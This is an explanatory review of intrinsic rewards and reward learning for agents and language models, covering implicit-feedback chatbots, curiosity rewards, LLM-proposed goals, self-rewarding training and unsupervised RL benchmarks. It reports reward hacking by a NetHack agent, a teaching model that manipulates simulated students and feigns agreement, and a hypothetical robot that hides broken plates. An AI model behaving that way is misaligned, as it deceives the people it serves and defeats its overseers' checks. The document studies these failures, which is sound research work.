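People rarely score a conversation, but their replies contain clues to whether they are enjoying it. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used such clues as rewards. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They calculated rewards from the text for positive sentiment, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha"), longer conversations, more words from the user, and similarity between the user's and the bot's messages. They also rewarded the bot for asking questions.

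The bots learned from this fixed collection instead of experimenting on people, which allowed the researchers to test them before release. To keep their language realistic, the method maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where r is the reward, π is the bot's policy, p is the original language model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, a bot asked a question at every turn and made each message as long as possible, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

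Ninety online workers then chatted with the bots and rated them on seven-point scales. Among bots trained on one reward each, the one rewarded for users' positive sentiment scored highest for quality, at 2.47. A bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 2.14, probably because people seldom voted, though the two scores' margins of error overlap.

A larger follow-up weakened the case for sentiment. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected 46,061 exchanges and recruited 80 raters. This time the sentiment bot scored 2.60 for quality and the voting bot 2.53, though the voting bot had a slightly higher total across all five ratings. The original language model, without reinforcement learning, scored 2.65 for quality and had a higher total than any of the trained bots. Training made users express more positive sentiment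 and laugh more, but it didn't make them think the conversation was better, partly because the trained bots repeated themselves.

These were small recurrent networks, much weaker than current language models, but people's reactions are still difficult to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit feedback contains no definite negatives and suffers from selection bias. A user who doesn't react may be dissatisfied or just busy, just as a caregiver's absence doesn't imply disapproval. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns instead from follow-up messages, in which users can say what was wrong. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the method correctly produces almost no learning signal.

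A model can learn what people like from their reactions, without their having to put it into words. In *Social Learning*, a list of publications, Jaques describes a 2018 project that recorded people's facial expressions as they looked at a model's sketches. After tuning on a small number of these recordings, the model produced drawings that people rated significantly higher.

Which reactions are useful depends on what the agent should learn. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained reward models on real caregivers' replies to children, then used those reward models to train small language models. Rewarding the kinds of sentences whose structure caregivers tend to reuse made the language models 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to produce a grammatical sentence. Rewarding sentences likely to get a warm response made them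 3 to 4 points less likely to do so, although their sentences got longer. None of the rewards reliably improved scores on tests of whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, so the models may have changed how they talked without learning new rules.

### Curiosity about a person

An agent can also ask people what they want. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The teacher wasn't told which. After each exchange, a second language model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference. The teacher's intrinsic reward was

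r = p_{t+1}(u*) − p_t(u*),

where u* is the student's true preference and p_t(u*) is the probability assigned to it after t exchanges. If a question raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher earns 0.4. Asking again earns at most another 0.1. The teacher also received a reward for the whole conversation at the end.

Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the curious teacher better adapted to the student in 75% of comparisons with a teacher trained without the bonus. Almost all of the gain came from students who liked stories, whom the ordinary teacher had adapted to poorly. But the curious teacher won only 40% of comparisons on general quality. A version that rewarded gains in the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on adaptation and 57.5% on general quality.

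When Wan and colleagues rewarded the probability itself at every turn instead of its increase, the teacher prolonged conversations to collect more reward. Rewarding the increase avoids this because the increase is a potential-based bonus, of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described.

Rewarding certainty, whether or not the guess was right, had a worse effect. The teacher steered every student towards hands-on activities, which made the student's apparent preference easy to predict. In one conversation, a student said they loved stories, and the teacher answered that it preferred hands-on learning "too". This teacher beat the ordinary one in 96% of comparisons with hands-on students and in 0.5% with the others. It also won 65% of comparisons on general quality, because the judge in those comparisons wasn't asked to consider what the student wanted.

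The reward for accuracy requires the student's true preference during training, which is easy to supply for a simulated student but would have to be found out first for a real one. The reward for certainty needs no such label, but it was the one that led to manipulation. Wan and colleagues also designed a task with a fitness adviser, but the 88% success rate they report for it came from a scripted agent, so it doesn't test the curiosity reward.

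### What internalisation adds to human-feedback training

Developers of language models already train reward models on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then trains to maximise that score, usually with the same penalty for moving away from the original model that the chatbots had. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 1 and two answers were equally likely at first, an answer that scores one point higher becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

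Rong and Kleiman-Weiner connect value internalisation to RLHF. In both, a learned reward model stands in for people, who can't judge every action. RLHF developers normally use this model during training and then release a policy that no longer learns from it. An agent with an internalised reward keeps the model and continues learning from it in places the caregiver never saw. Internalisation would therefore give a household robot a way to judge new habits, in addition to the good habits it gets from RLHF alone.

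This makes errors in the reward model more serious. If a language model starts to exploit its reward model, developers can stop training and collect new comparisons. An agent on its own could spend years finding behaviors that its internal reward model overrates. The looping agent found one within a single experiment. Occasional visits from the caregiver would help, but the agent would need to know when to ask for one.

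Current language models are moving towards learning from people after release. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains them on users' conversations, including each user's long conversation history. Those experiments used a fixed set of conversations, and a deployed model that continually updates from its own conversations is still a proposal.

### Whose values?

An agent learns the values of the people who give it feedback. The 2020 chatbots learned from online workers in the United States, and Jaques and colleagues recommend collecting more representative conversations before deploying such a system. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, to people playing a cooking game. The reward inferred from Latino participants gave more weight to altruistic behaviour than the one inferred from White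 participants. An agent trained on both groups together might learn an average of their values that describes neither group.

Some of the values don't come from the feedback. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The underlying language models already showed this difference before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. A robot whose internal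 reward started from a language model might therefore value things that nobody in its household had taught it to value.

Caregivers also reward only what they notice. If a robot hides broken plates at the back of a cupboard and its owner praises the tidy kitchen, the internal model may learn to reward hiding them. The robot would then keep rewarding itself for hiding broken plates long after the owner had left.

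## Can a language model decide what is worth doing?

A household robot rewarded for novelty or learning progress could spend years rearranging a cutlery drawer, because each arrangement would be new and the robot would get better at producing it. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that a large world contains endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would find interesting. Formulas for measuring how interesting a task is tend to have loopholes of this kind. People easily recognise a pointless task but struggle to define one. They have also written a great deal about what they find useful, surprising or dull, and language models learn from that writing, so researchers have used these models to supply goals, rewards and tasks.

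### Goals suggested by a model

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, wanted an agent to try varied goals that were sensible and possible in its current situation. It should chop a tree only if one is in view, for example, and never try to drink one. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A captioning program describes the agent's situation in words.
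2. A language model reads this description and suggests goals, such as putting the cup in the cupboard.
3. The agent acts, and a captioning program describes what it just did.
4. A second language model turns this caption and each goal into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The agent receives

r = maxᵢ cos(E(caption), E(gᵢ)),

where E is the list of numbers, gᵢ is one of the suggested goals, and cos is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. If the result is below a threshold, the agent receives nothing. It can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

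Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft similar to Craftax. ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode without access to the list of achievements. Agents rewarded only for novelty, including RND agents, unlocked fewer than three, while an agent rewarded for every sensible goal unlocked about nine. Common sense was more valuable in this test because the researchers had added many useless actions to the game, such as eating a zombie.

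About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. An agent that relies on such suggestions may never learn a skill that the model leaves out. In a simulated house with misplaced objects, another model correctly rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places for an object but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Some of these mistakes were debatable, such as when the model classed the living-room table as a right place for a vase and the people who were asked disagreed.

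ELLM removes the need to write a reward for each goal, but people still have to supply the captions, the prompt and the threshold. In most tests the captions came from the simulator, though Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on a mixture of human and synthetic descriptions. Its captions often included achievements that hadn't happened, and the agents performed worse with it, but still fairly well.

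### A reward learned from a model's preferences

Consulting a language model throughout training can be slow and expensive. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, consulted one beforehand instead. They used NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that shows a short text message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers collect recordings of play and pair up the messages.
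2. A language model, here Llama 2, picks the better message in each pair or declines to choose.
3. The researchers train a small network to give each message a score, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). If one message scores a point higher than another, this probability is about 73%.
4. The agent receives the score of each message it encounters, provided it is above a threshold. The reward shrinks each time the message reappears in an episode.

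Reward models for RLHF learn in much the same way, but from people's choices. Motif does not require the language model to interpret the agent's individual movements.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score rushed into deeper, more dangerous levels, while the Motif agent fought more monsters and lived longer. Motif agents also made progress on two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level. Agents with only the task reward, or with RND added, always failed these tasks. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model rewards events that usually precede a discovery. An RND agent has to go through a door to learn that doors lead to new places, but a Motif agent earns a reward as soon as the door opens.

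The result depends partly on the game's score. The recordings came from an agent that had trained for a billion steps to maximise that score, and the usual prompt included hints that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs were good. Motif did better with these hints, but still did well without them.

Combining Motif with a task reward led to a case of reward hacking. The task was to find a character called the oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, yet it almost never left the first level. It waited until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the game recorded a success.

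Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't find this trick, probably because they lacked the skills to survive long enough. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle. A designer could hardly have predicted either outcome from the prompts.

Adding a language model doesn't always help. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) had Llama 3.2 rate from 0 to 10 how much each new situation would help an agent fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added this rating to a novelty bonus and reported a significant improvement. But they ran each version only three times, and the most successful run used the novelty bonus alone. The language model was also given the goal, so its ratings were closer to a task reward than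 to a general reward.

### Filtering and inventing tasks

OMNI uses a language model to filter tasks. It measures the agent's learning progress on each task and uses that to weight how often the agent practices it. Given the tasks the agent can already do, the language model predicts which others people would find interesting, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each task labeled boring by 0.001. If a robot is making equal progress on stacking three cups, stacking four cups and filling the kettle, and the model labels both stacking tasks boring, the robot spends 99.8% of its practice on the kettle.

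Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter with a mix of 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. Agents that picked tasks at random learned 3 of the interesting tasks, agents that followed learning progress learned 9, and OMNI agents learned 14. OMNI agents also learned more tasks overall, 82 compared with 55 for learning progress alone, although they had practised few of the boring ones. The researchers had decided in advance that variations on a task, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, were boring. GPT-3 reproduced this judgement almost perfectly, but the experiment does not show that it could find interesting tasks that nobody had thought of.

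In OMNI's simulated kitchen experiment, which had no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 read what the agent could and couldn't do, proposed three new tasks, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each one. For example, when the agent could find a potato and a knife but couldn't yet pick up an apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The agents learned more tasks this way than by practising randomly generated ones, many of which were too hard. Like other success tests in simulators, the code relied on the simulator's own records, such as whether the potato was sliced.

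Later systems gave language models more of the work. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the code for each new environment. A second check then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive to judge whether it is new. By 2026, language models in Bolouri and colleagues' Habitats were proposing and writing whole reward functions.

### A curriculum in Minecraft

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 choose the tasks and also carry them out. Their agent, Voyager, played Minecraft by repeating this cycle:

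1. GPT-4 reads the agent's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures, then proposes a task that shouldn't be too hard.
2. It writes a program for the task, runs it, and revises it in response to errors.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the program succeeded and suggests improvements if it didn't.
4. Voyager stores each successful program with a description, so that later programs can use it. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

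Voyager learns only by adding to its stored programs and its record of past tasks. It has no numerical reward and the model's weights never change, so it isn't a reinforcement learner in the usual sense. It discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds, more than three times as many as the other language-model agents tested. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the second copy's judgement reduced it by 73%.

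The prompt still gave Voyager the overall purpose of discovering as many diverse things as possible. *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes that the part of the prompt that guides task choice focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond. GPT-4 had also learned about Minecraft from the internet, so the experiment can't separate discovery from recall. Its knowledge was sometimes wrong, as when it proposed making a copper sword, which the game didn't have.

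### Language models that train themselves

A language model can also serve as both learner and judge. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match a known solution, which requires people to provide solutions. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead rewarded a model for being confident. Their method, Intuitor, measures confidence at each token, which is a word or part of a word, and takes the average over the answer:

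C = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ).

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for the i-th token, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. A model that gives each of them the same probability scores 0 bits. The score is about 0.6 bits if one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, and about 3 bits if one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

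For each problem, the model writes seven answers. The algorithm makes answers with above-average confidence more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People still supplied the 7,500 training problems, but no solutions.

The table gives results, in percentages, for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after training on these problems. In the "most common answer" method, the model earned a reward each time its answer matched the one it gave most often.

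| Reward for | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting what code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for confidence made it solve more test problems, not just become more confident. This worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and better in programming, which the model hadn't practised. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole chain of reasoning instead of just the final answer.

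But the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics. Rewarding its most common answer, right or wrong, worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, which suggests that training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. A smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, largely because it stopped producing repetitive text and began writing coherent solutions.

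A lifelong learner also needs some way to find out that it is wrong. Intuitor's reward contains no information from outside the model, so a confident mistake gets the same reward as a confident correct answer. In Wan and colleagues' teaching experiment, rewarding certainty led the teacher to manipulate its students.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents its own programming problems, such as predicting the output of a short program, and then tries to solve them. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to write it down. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves, which pushes it towards problems it can learn from. A robot can't check whether a kitchen is tidy enough by running a program, and Zhao and colleagues note that methods of this kind are often restricted to particular types of task.

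### What agents do without a task

Each of these systems has a built-in procedure for setting goals or problems. Two more recent studies gave language-model agents greater freedom.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, access to a folder of files and told it to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for detecting square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. When it did not record a task, it often repeated it. It explored the folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and often got stuck rereading the same files. Nachkov and colleagues suggest training models to choose tasks and manage their memory, since developers normally train them to solve problems that someone else has set.

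*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, reports very different results with a more capable model. Thirteen agents, all named Eko, each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with no task. Each was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The island had platforms, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received each object's name, shape and position as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

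Every hour, the experimenters' software cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, including a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. The model's weights never changed. Each session began with the word "Begin", and if the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Another file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and very fond of exploring.

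The agents built towers, climbed platforms and made pictures out of cubes. One spelled its name, turned the ring into a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. When it accidentally threw the ring into the ocean, it built a heart as a memorial. Another agent celebrated a record of 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, less time than a thrown cube needed to come down. It had been catching the cubes just after releasing them, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

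Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour meets four classic criteria for play. The agents invented unnecessary rules, returned to activities in new forms, used objects for make-believe, and pursued goals they could change or drop. The criteria describe behaviour, and the researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed it.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the experienced agents four goals, each in a fresh copy of the island with a one-hour limit. They compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model and instructions but no experience of the island.

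| Goal | 30 hours of experience | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Objects placed on the Spire, on average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Threw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 | Fewer than half |
| Tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five. To build more, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this during their 30 hours. Because the two groups differed only in the contents of their files, the benefit must have come from what the agents had written. The study had no group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks, so it doesn't show that play teaches more than other kinds of practice.

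To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files, then ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal. They did this for three agents:

- Without its notes on making cubes from the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its results on the other goals didn't change.
- Another agent had discovered that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Without this note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire by throwing. But it placed more objects there when it could use any method, probably because it went back to carrying them up.
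- A third agent wrongly believed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. Erasing this belief made its towers taller.

Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any built by an inexperienced agent. False notes can also keep an agent from having the experiences that would correct them. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and added an instruction not to waste time on it. The agent never got onto a platform in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards.

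The agents also learned something the researchers didn't know. Six or seven of them (the paper gives both figures) discovered the mid-jump throw, which worked because thrown objects kept some of the agent's speed. GPT-5.5 had added this rule unasked when it wrote the island's code. One agent tested the idea by throwing a block while falling and correctly predicted that it wouldn't go as high.

### How much of the curiosity comes from people?

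The instruction to be curious doesn't seem to explain the agents' behaviour. Five more agents ran without it and with a much shorter system prompt, and their range of activities was not clearly different. They still had files for recording what they learned and received automatic messages telling them to continue, so some encouragement remained.

The choice of model seems to matter more. With the full instructions, agents running GPT-5.5 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far less than the Claude agents. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and overall the five spent more time resting or editing their files. They also used different coding assistants from the Claude agents, which may explain part of the difference. Another Claude model rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced each one, and it scored Claude Opus 4.7 about five times as high as the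 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each criterion for play.

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been repeating examples from their training data, because they had never seen the island and what they learned there made them better at later tasks. This is good evidence that the agents acquired new knowledge, but it doesn't show that their interests were new. Basketball, bowling, a Christmas tree and the constellation Orion all come from human culture, and names such as "Spire" and "Peak" may have suggested climbing. Developers also train their models to behave in particular ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that training from the effects of human text.

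Inherited interests can help an agent explore. Du and colleagues cite a study in which people explored a video game much less effectively after researchers removed familiar visual clues, such as the recognizable shape of a key. Human curiosity also relies on knowing what things are usually for. A robot that already knows cupboards are worth opening can spend its time learning what is inside them.

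It is less clear whether such interests can keep an agent learning for years. When sessions ran for more than a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers reset each session every hour. One agent then made a new picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier pictures and choosing a subject it hadn't used. This looks a lot like the robot that only counts higher, though a naive observer could call it open-ended by Sigaud and colleagues' definition.

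Human knowledge can also mislead an agent in an unfamiliar world. One Eko agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic. The island's physics doesn't include air, so this explanation couldn't be right, though it would have been a reasonable guess on Earth.

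## How much does learning without task rewards help once a task arrives?

To measure what an agent gained by exploring without a task reward, researchers give it a task and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch. The agent has to perform the task immediately in a *zero-shot* test, but first gets a little practice with the task's reward in a *few-shot* test. Researchers usually report its score as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on that task alone.

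### The first shared benchmark

Until 2021, researchers tested their intrinsic rewards on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, so nobody could tell which reward worked best. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight methods using the same learning algorithm. Each agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot or robot arm. It explored for 2 million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to practise a task such as running, jumping or reaching a target. To solve the benchmark, the agent had to match one that had trained on the task for 2 million steps.

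No method did, and the best reached 40% to 70%. When agents received exact readings of their bodies' positions and speeds, one that had never explored did about as well as most of those that had. Exploring helped more when agents had to learn from images. But in 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer left later performance the same or worse, which is discouraging for an agent meant to explore for years.

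Agents that explore without a task reward can still receive hints about the task. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that some skill-discovery methods, including DIAYN, trained agents with a signal marking the end of an episode. In some common test environments this signal is closely related to the task, and the methods perform much worse without it.

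Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, came close to solving URLB by having the agent learn a world model while it explored. With images as input, a world-model agent that hadn't explored scored 28% after the 100,000 steps of practice. Plan2Explore scored 77%, and their own method, which also used the model to plan, scored 94%.

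Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's world model, which still correctly predicts what its actions will do when the task changes. Habits and value estimates learned from an intrinsic reward may be useless for the new task. The researchers therefore always kept the world model and discarded the value estimates. They kept the exploring policy only for tasks with a dense reward, so a person had to know in advance whether the task's reward would be dense.

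### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues extended this approach to 24 intrinsic rewards in November 2026. They sorted them into three families:

- **Curiosity** (nine rewards) depends on the agent's predictions, for example on their errors, their rate of improvement or the disagreement between several models.
- **Entropy** (four rewards) favours states unlike those the agent has already visited, even if it could have predicted them.
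- **Competency** (eleven rewards) favours outcomes that depend reliably on the agent's own choices. This family includes empowerment and skill discovery.

All 24 ran in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences the model imagines. Keller and colleagues wanted to know which reward leads an agent to the most useful experience, so they separated that experience from the policy that collected it:

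1. An exploration policy acts in the environment and learns only from the intrinsic reward.
2. The world model trains on the resulting experience. The intrinsic reward affects the model only by determining what the agent encounters.
3. For the zero-shot test, a separate task policy trains entirely in the model's imagination, where a small network predicts the task reward.
4. For the few-shot test, the researchers discard the task policy and the reward predictor but keep the world model and the stored experience. A new policy trains briefly in imagination and then practises in the environment.

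The reward predictor learns from task rewards that the environment provided during exploration, although the explorer was not trained to maximise them. "Zero-shot" therefore means that the agent has not practised the task, even though it has information about the reward. Before a robot in a real kitchen could train this way, somebody would have to score its recorded experience.

After a million steps, many of the exploration methods matched task-trained agents across 25 simple simulated control tasks in which agents sensed their own joints. Agents that had explored with the two-legged walker could also stand, walk and run about as well as agents trained for each task, even when they learned from images.

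Craftax was much harder. After agents had explored it for 5 million steps, the best zero-shot score was 51% of a task-trained agent's. Since the walkers had coped with images, Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the game itself, where one achievement often depends on several earlier ones. For example, an agent must gather materials and build a table before it can make a stone pickaxe.

The benefit of exploration was clearer once the agents had practiced. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The 3.1 million figure is approximate because the explorer always took its preferred action when tested, while the learning curve it was compared with came from an agent that chose its actions partly at random.

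The saving of about 2.6 million steps doesn't include the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single task, the agent would have needed less experience overall if it had trained on the task from the start. If exploration saved as many steps on every new task, the total saving would exceed 5 million steps by the second task. A household robot will have many tasks, so it's reasonable to expect an overall saving there, but the experiment had only one task in Craftax.

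### Simple rewards and control-seeking rewards

Simple curiosity rewards often did as well as elaborate ones. The table gives each method's advantage, after practice, over an agent that hadn't explored, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of world model and environment (Craftax, and the walker with joint readings or images).

| What earns the reward | Simple version | More elaborate versions |
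|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Plain error: 17.7 | ICM: 12.8; C-TeC: 0.8 |
| Disagreement between models | Variance: 19.8 | MAX: 18.0; CIG: 10.7 |
| Error in copying a random network | RND: 20.1 | Never Give Up: 23.8 |
| Distance from remembered states | APT: −1.7 | Proto-RL: 25.8 |

ICM and C-TeC learn special features for computing their rewards, but Dreamer's world model already supplies good ones. Never Give Up's additional memory of each episode did help, as did Proto-RL's grouping of similar observations. C-TeC and CIG had both done better in their inventors' experiments. But Keller and colleagues had to adapt every method to Dreamer, and their version of APT differs substantially from the original, so these figures don't settle which published method is best.

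Competency methods, which reward an agent for controlling its environment, did poorly when agents learned from images. Many gave no benefit in Craftax, although several had beaten random exploration in simple control tasks. Keller and colleagues suspect that these methods have trouble estimating mutual information from images.

The study was also a hard test for this family. Skill-discovery agents could not use their skills in the task, because only their experience carried over. The empowerment rewards covered only one step ahead, and most were simplified versions. METRA, which had learned to move robots from images alone, was not among the 24, though a method with a similar reward was. The results therefore show that these agents collected less useful experience, but not that learned skills are useless.

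### When more imagination hurts

An agent can prepare for a task by practising longer in its world model, which requires computation but no new experience. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates of the task policy in the world model. For the walker with images, more updates improved both its zero-shot score and its score after practice.

In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the zero-shot score but made the agent worse at learning from later practice. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped improving and later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model simulated familiar situations accurately but not the steps needed for further progress, so the policy became fixed on what it could already do. Similarly, a household robot that rehearsed rinsing plates thousands of times in a model without a working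 dishwasher could be slow to try a real one.

The robot-arm tests came closest to that setting. An arm in a simulated kitchen explored for a million steps, then faced six tasks. RND succeeded at the microwave task in every attempt. Only Proto-RL succeeded at the bottom-burner task, in 20% of attempts, and no method succeeded at the hinged-cabinet task. Exploring a kitchen without task rewards could therefore leave a robot very good at one task there and unable to do another.

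### Learning the policies before the reward

Even a zero-shot agent in Keller and colleagues' study has to train a new policy in imagination for each task. Touati and colleagues define *zero-shot reinforcement learning* more strictly: after learning without rewards, the agent must produce a good policy for any reward it receives, with no further training or planning.

This is possible because the value of a policy depends on two separate things, which are where the policy takes the agent and how much reward it finds there. The *successor measure* M(s, a, s′) is the discounted number of future visits to the state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The value of the action is

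Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose a robot knows two policies and the discount rate is 0.9, so its discounted future visits add up to 10. One policy gives 6 visits to the sink and 4 to the table, and the other gives 1 to the sink and 9 to the table. If each visit to the sink earns 1 and the table earns nothing, the policies are worth 6 and 1. If the owner reverses the rewards, they are worth 4 and 9. The robot can switch policies at once because M hasn't changed.

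A real agent has too many states and policies to list. *Forward-backward representations* compress M into two neural networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′).

Here z is a list of numbers that identifies a policy, and ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the agent's experience. B summarises a state as a list of numbers, and F summarises the future that follows an action under policy z. Putting this into the formula for value gives

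Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s)B(s) over past experience.

Everything about the task is now in z_r. During training, the agent learns, for every z, a policy that chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When a reward arrives, the agent only has to calculate z_r and follow the policy for that z. To reach a particular state, it uses that state's B as z.

With a limited number of features, the resulting policy is optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features the agent has learned. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also states this condition. If B gives the same numbers for a clean plate and a dirty one, no label can represent a task that rewards only clean plates.

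On 13 simulated control tasks, Touati and colleagues' agents reached 85% of the score of agents trained with rewards on the same recordings. That result required recordings from an agent that had explored well.

### Humanoids and four-legged robots

Exploring well is hard for a humanoid because most random movements end in a fall. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses about 29 hours of recorded human movement to guide a simulated humanoid. The paper's model, Meta Motivo, learns forward and backward networks while a second objective keeps its policies close to the recordings.

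An agent that first learned without task rewards was tested on 45 rewards for behaviour such as jumping or moving forward. It scored 61% as high as agents trained separately on each reward, and a larger version scored 72%. Across rewards, target poses and movements to imitate, the original agent averaged 73.4% of the best specialists' performance.

Fifty people then watched clips from the reward tasks. They judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists succeeded about equally often, although the specialists earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in 4%. The hand-written rewards did not specify natural movement, which Meta Motivo had learned from the recordings.

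A designer still has to write a reward for each new behaviour, but Meta Motivo needs only about 12 seconds to compute a policy and run it for an episode. The designer can therefore see the behaviour a reward produces and correct the reward without training another agent. This makes reward engineering much faster, at least for movements the model can perform. Meta Motivo can't manipulate objects or navigate, and it has trouble with movements on the ground.

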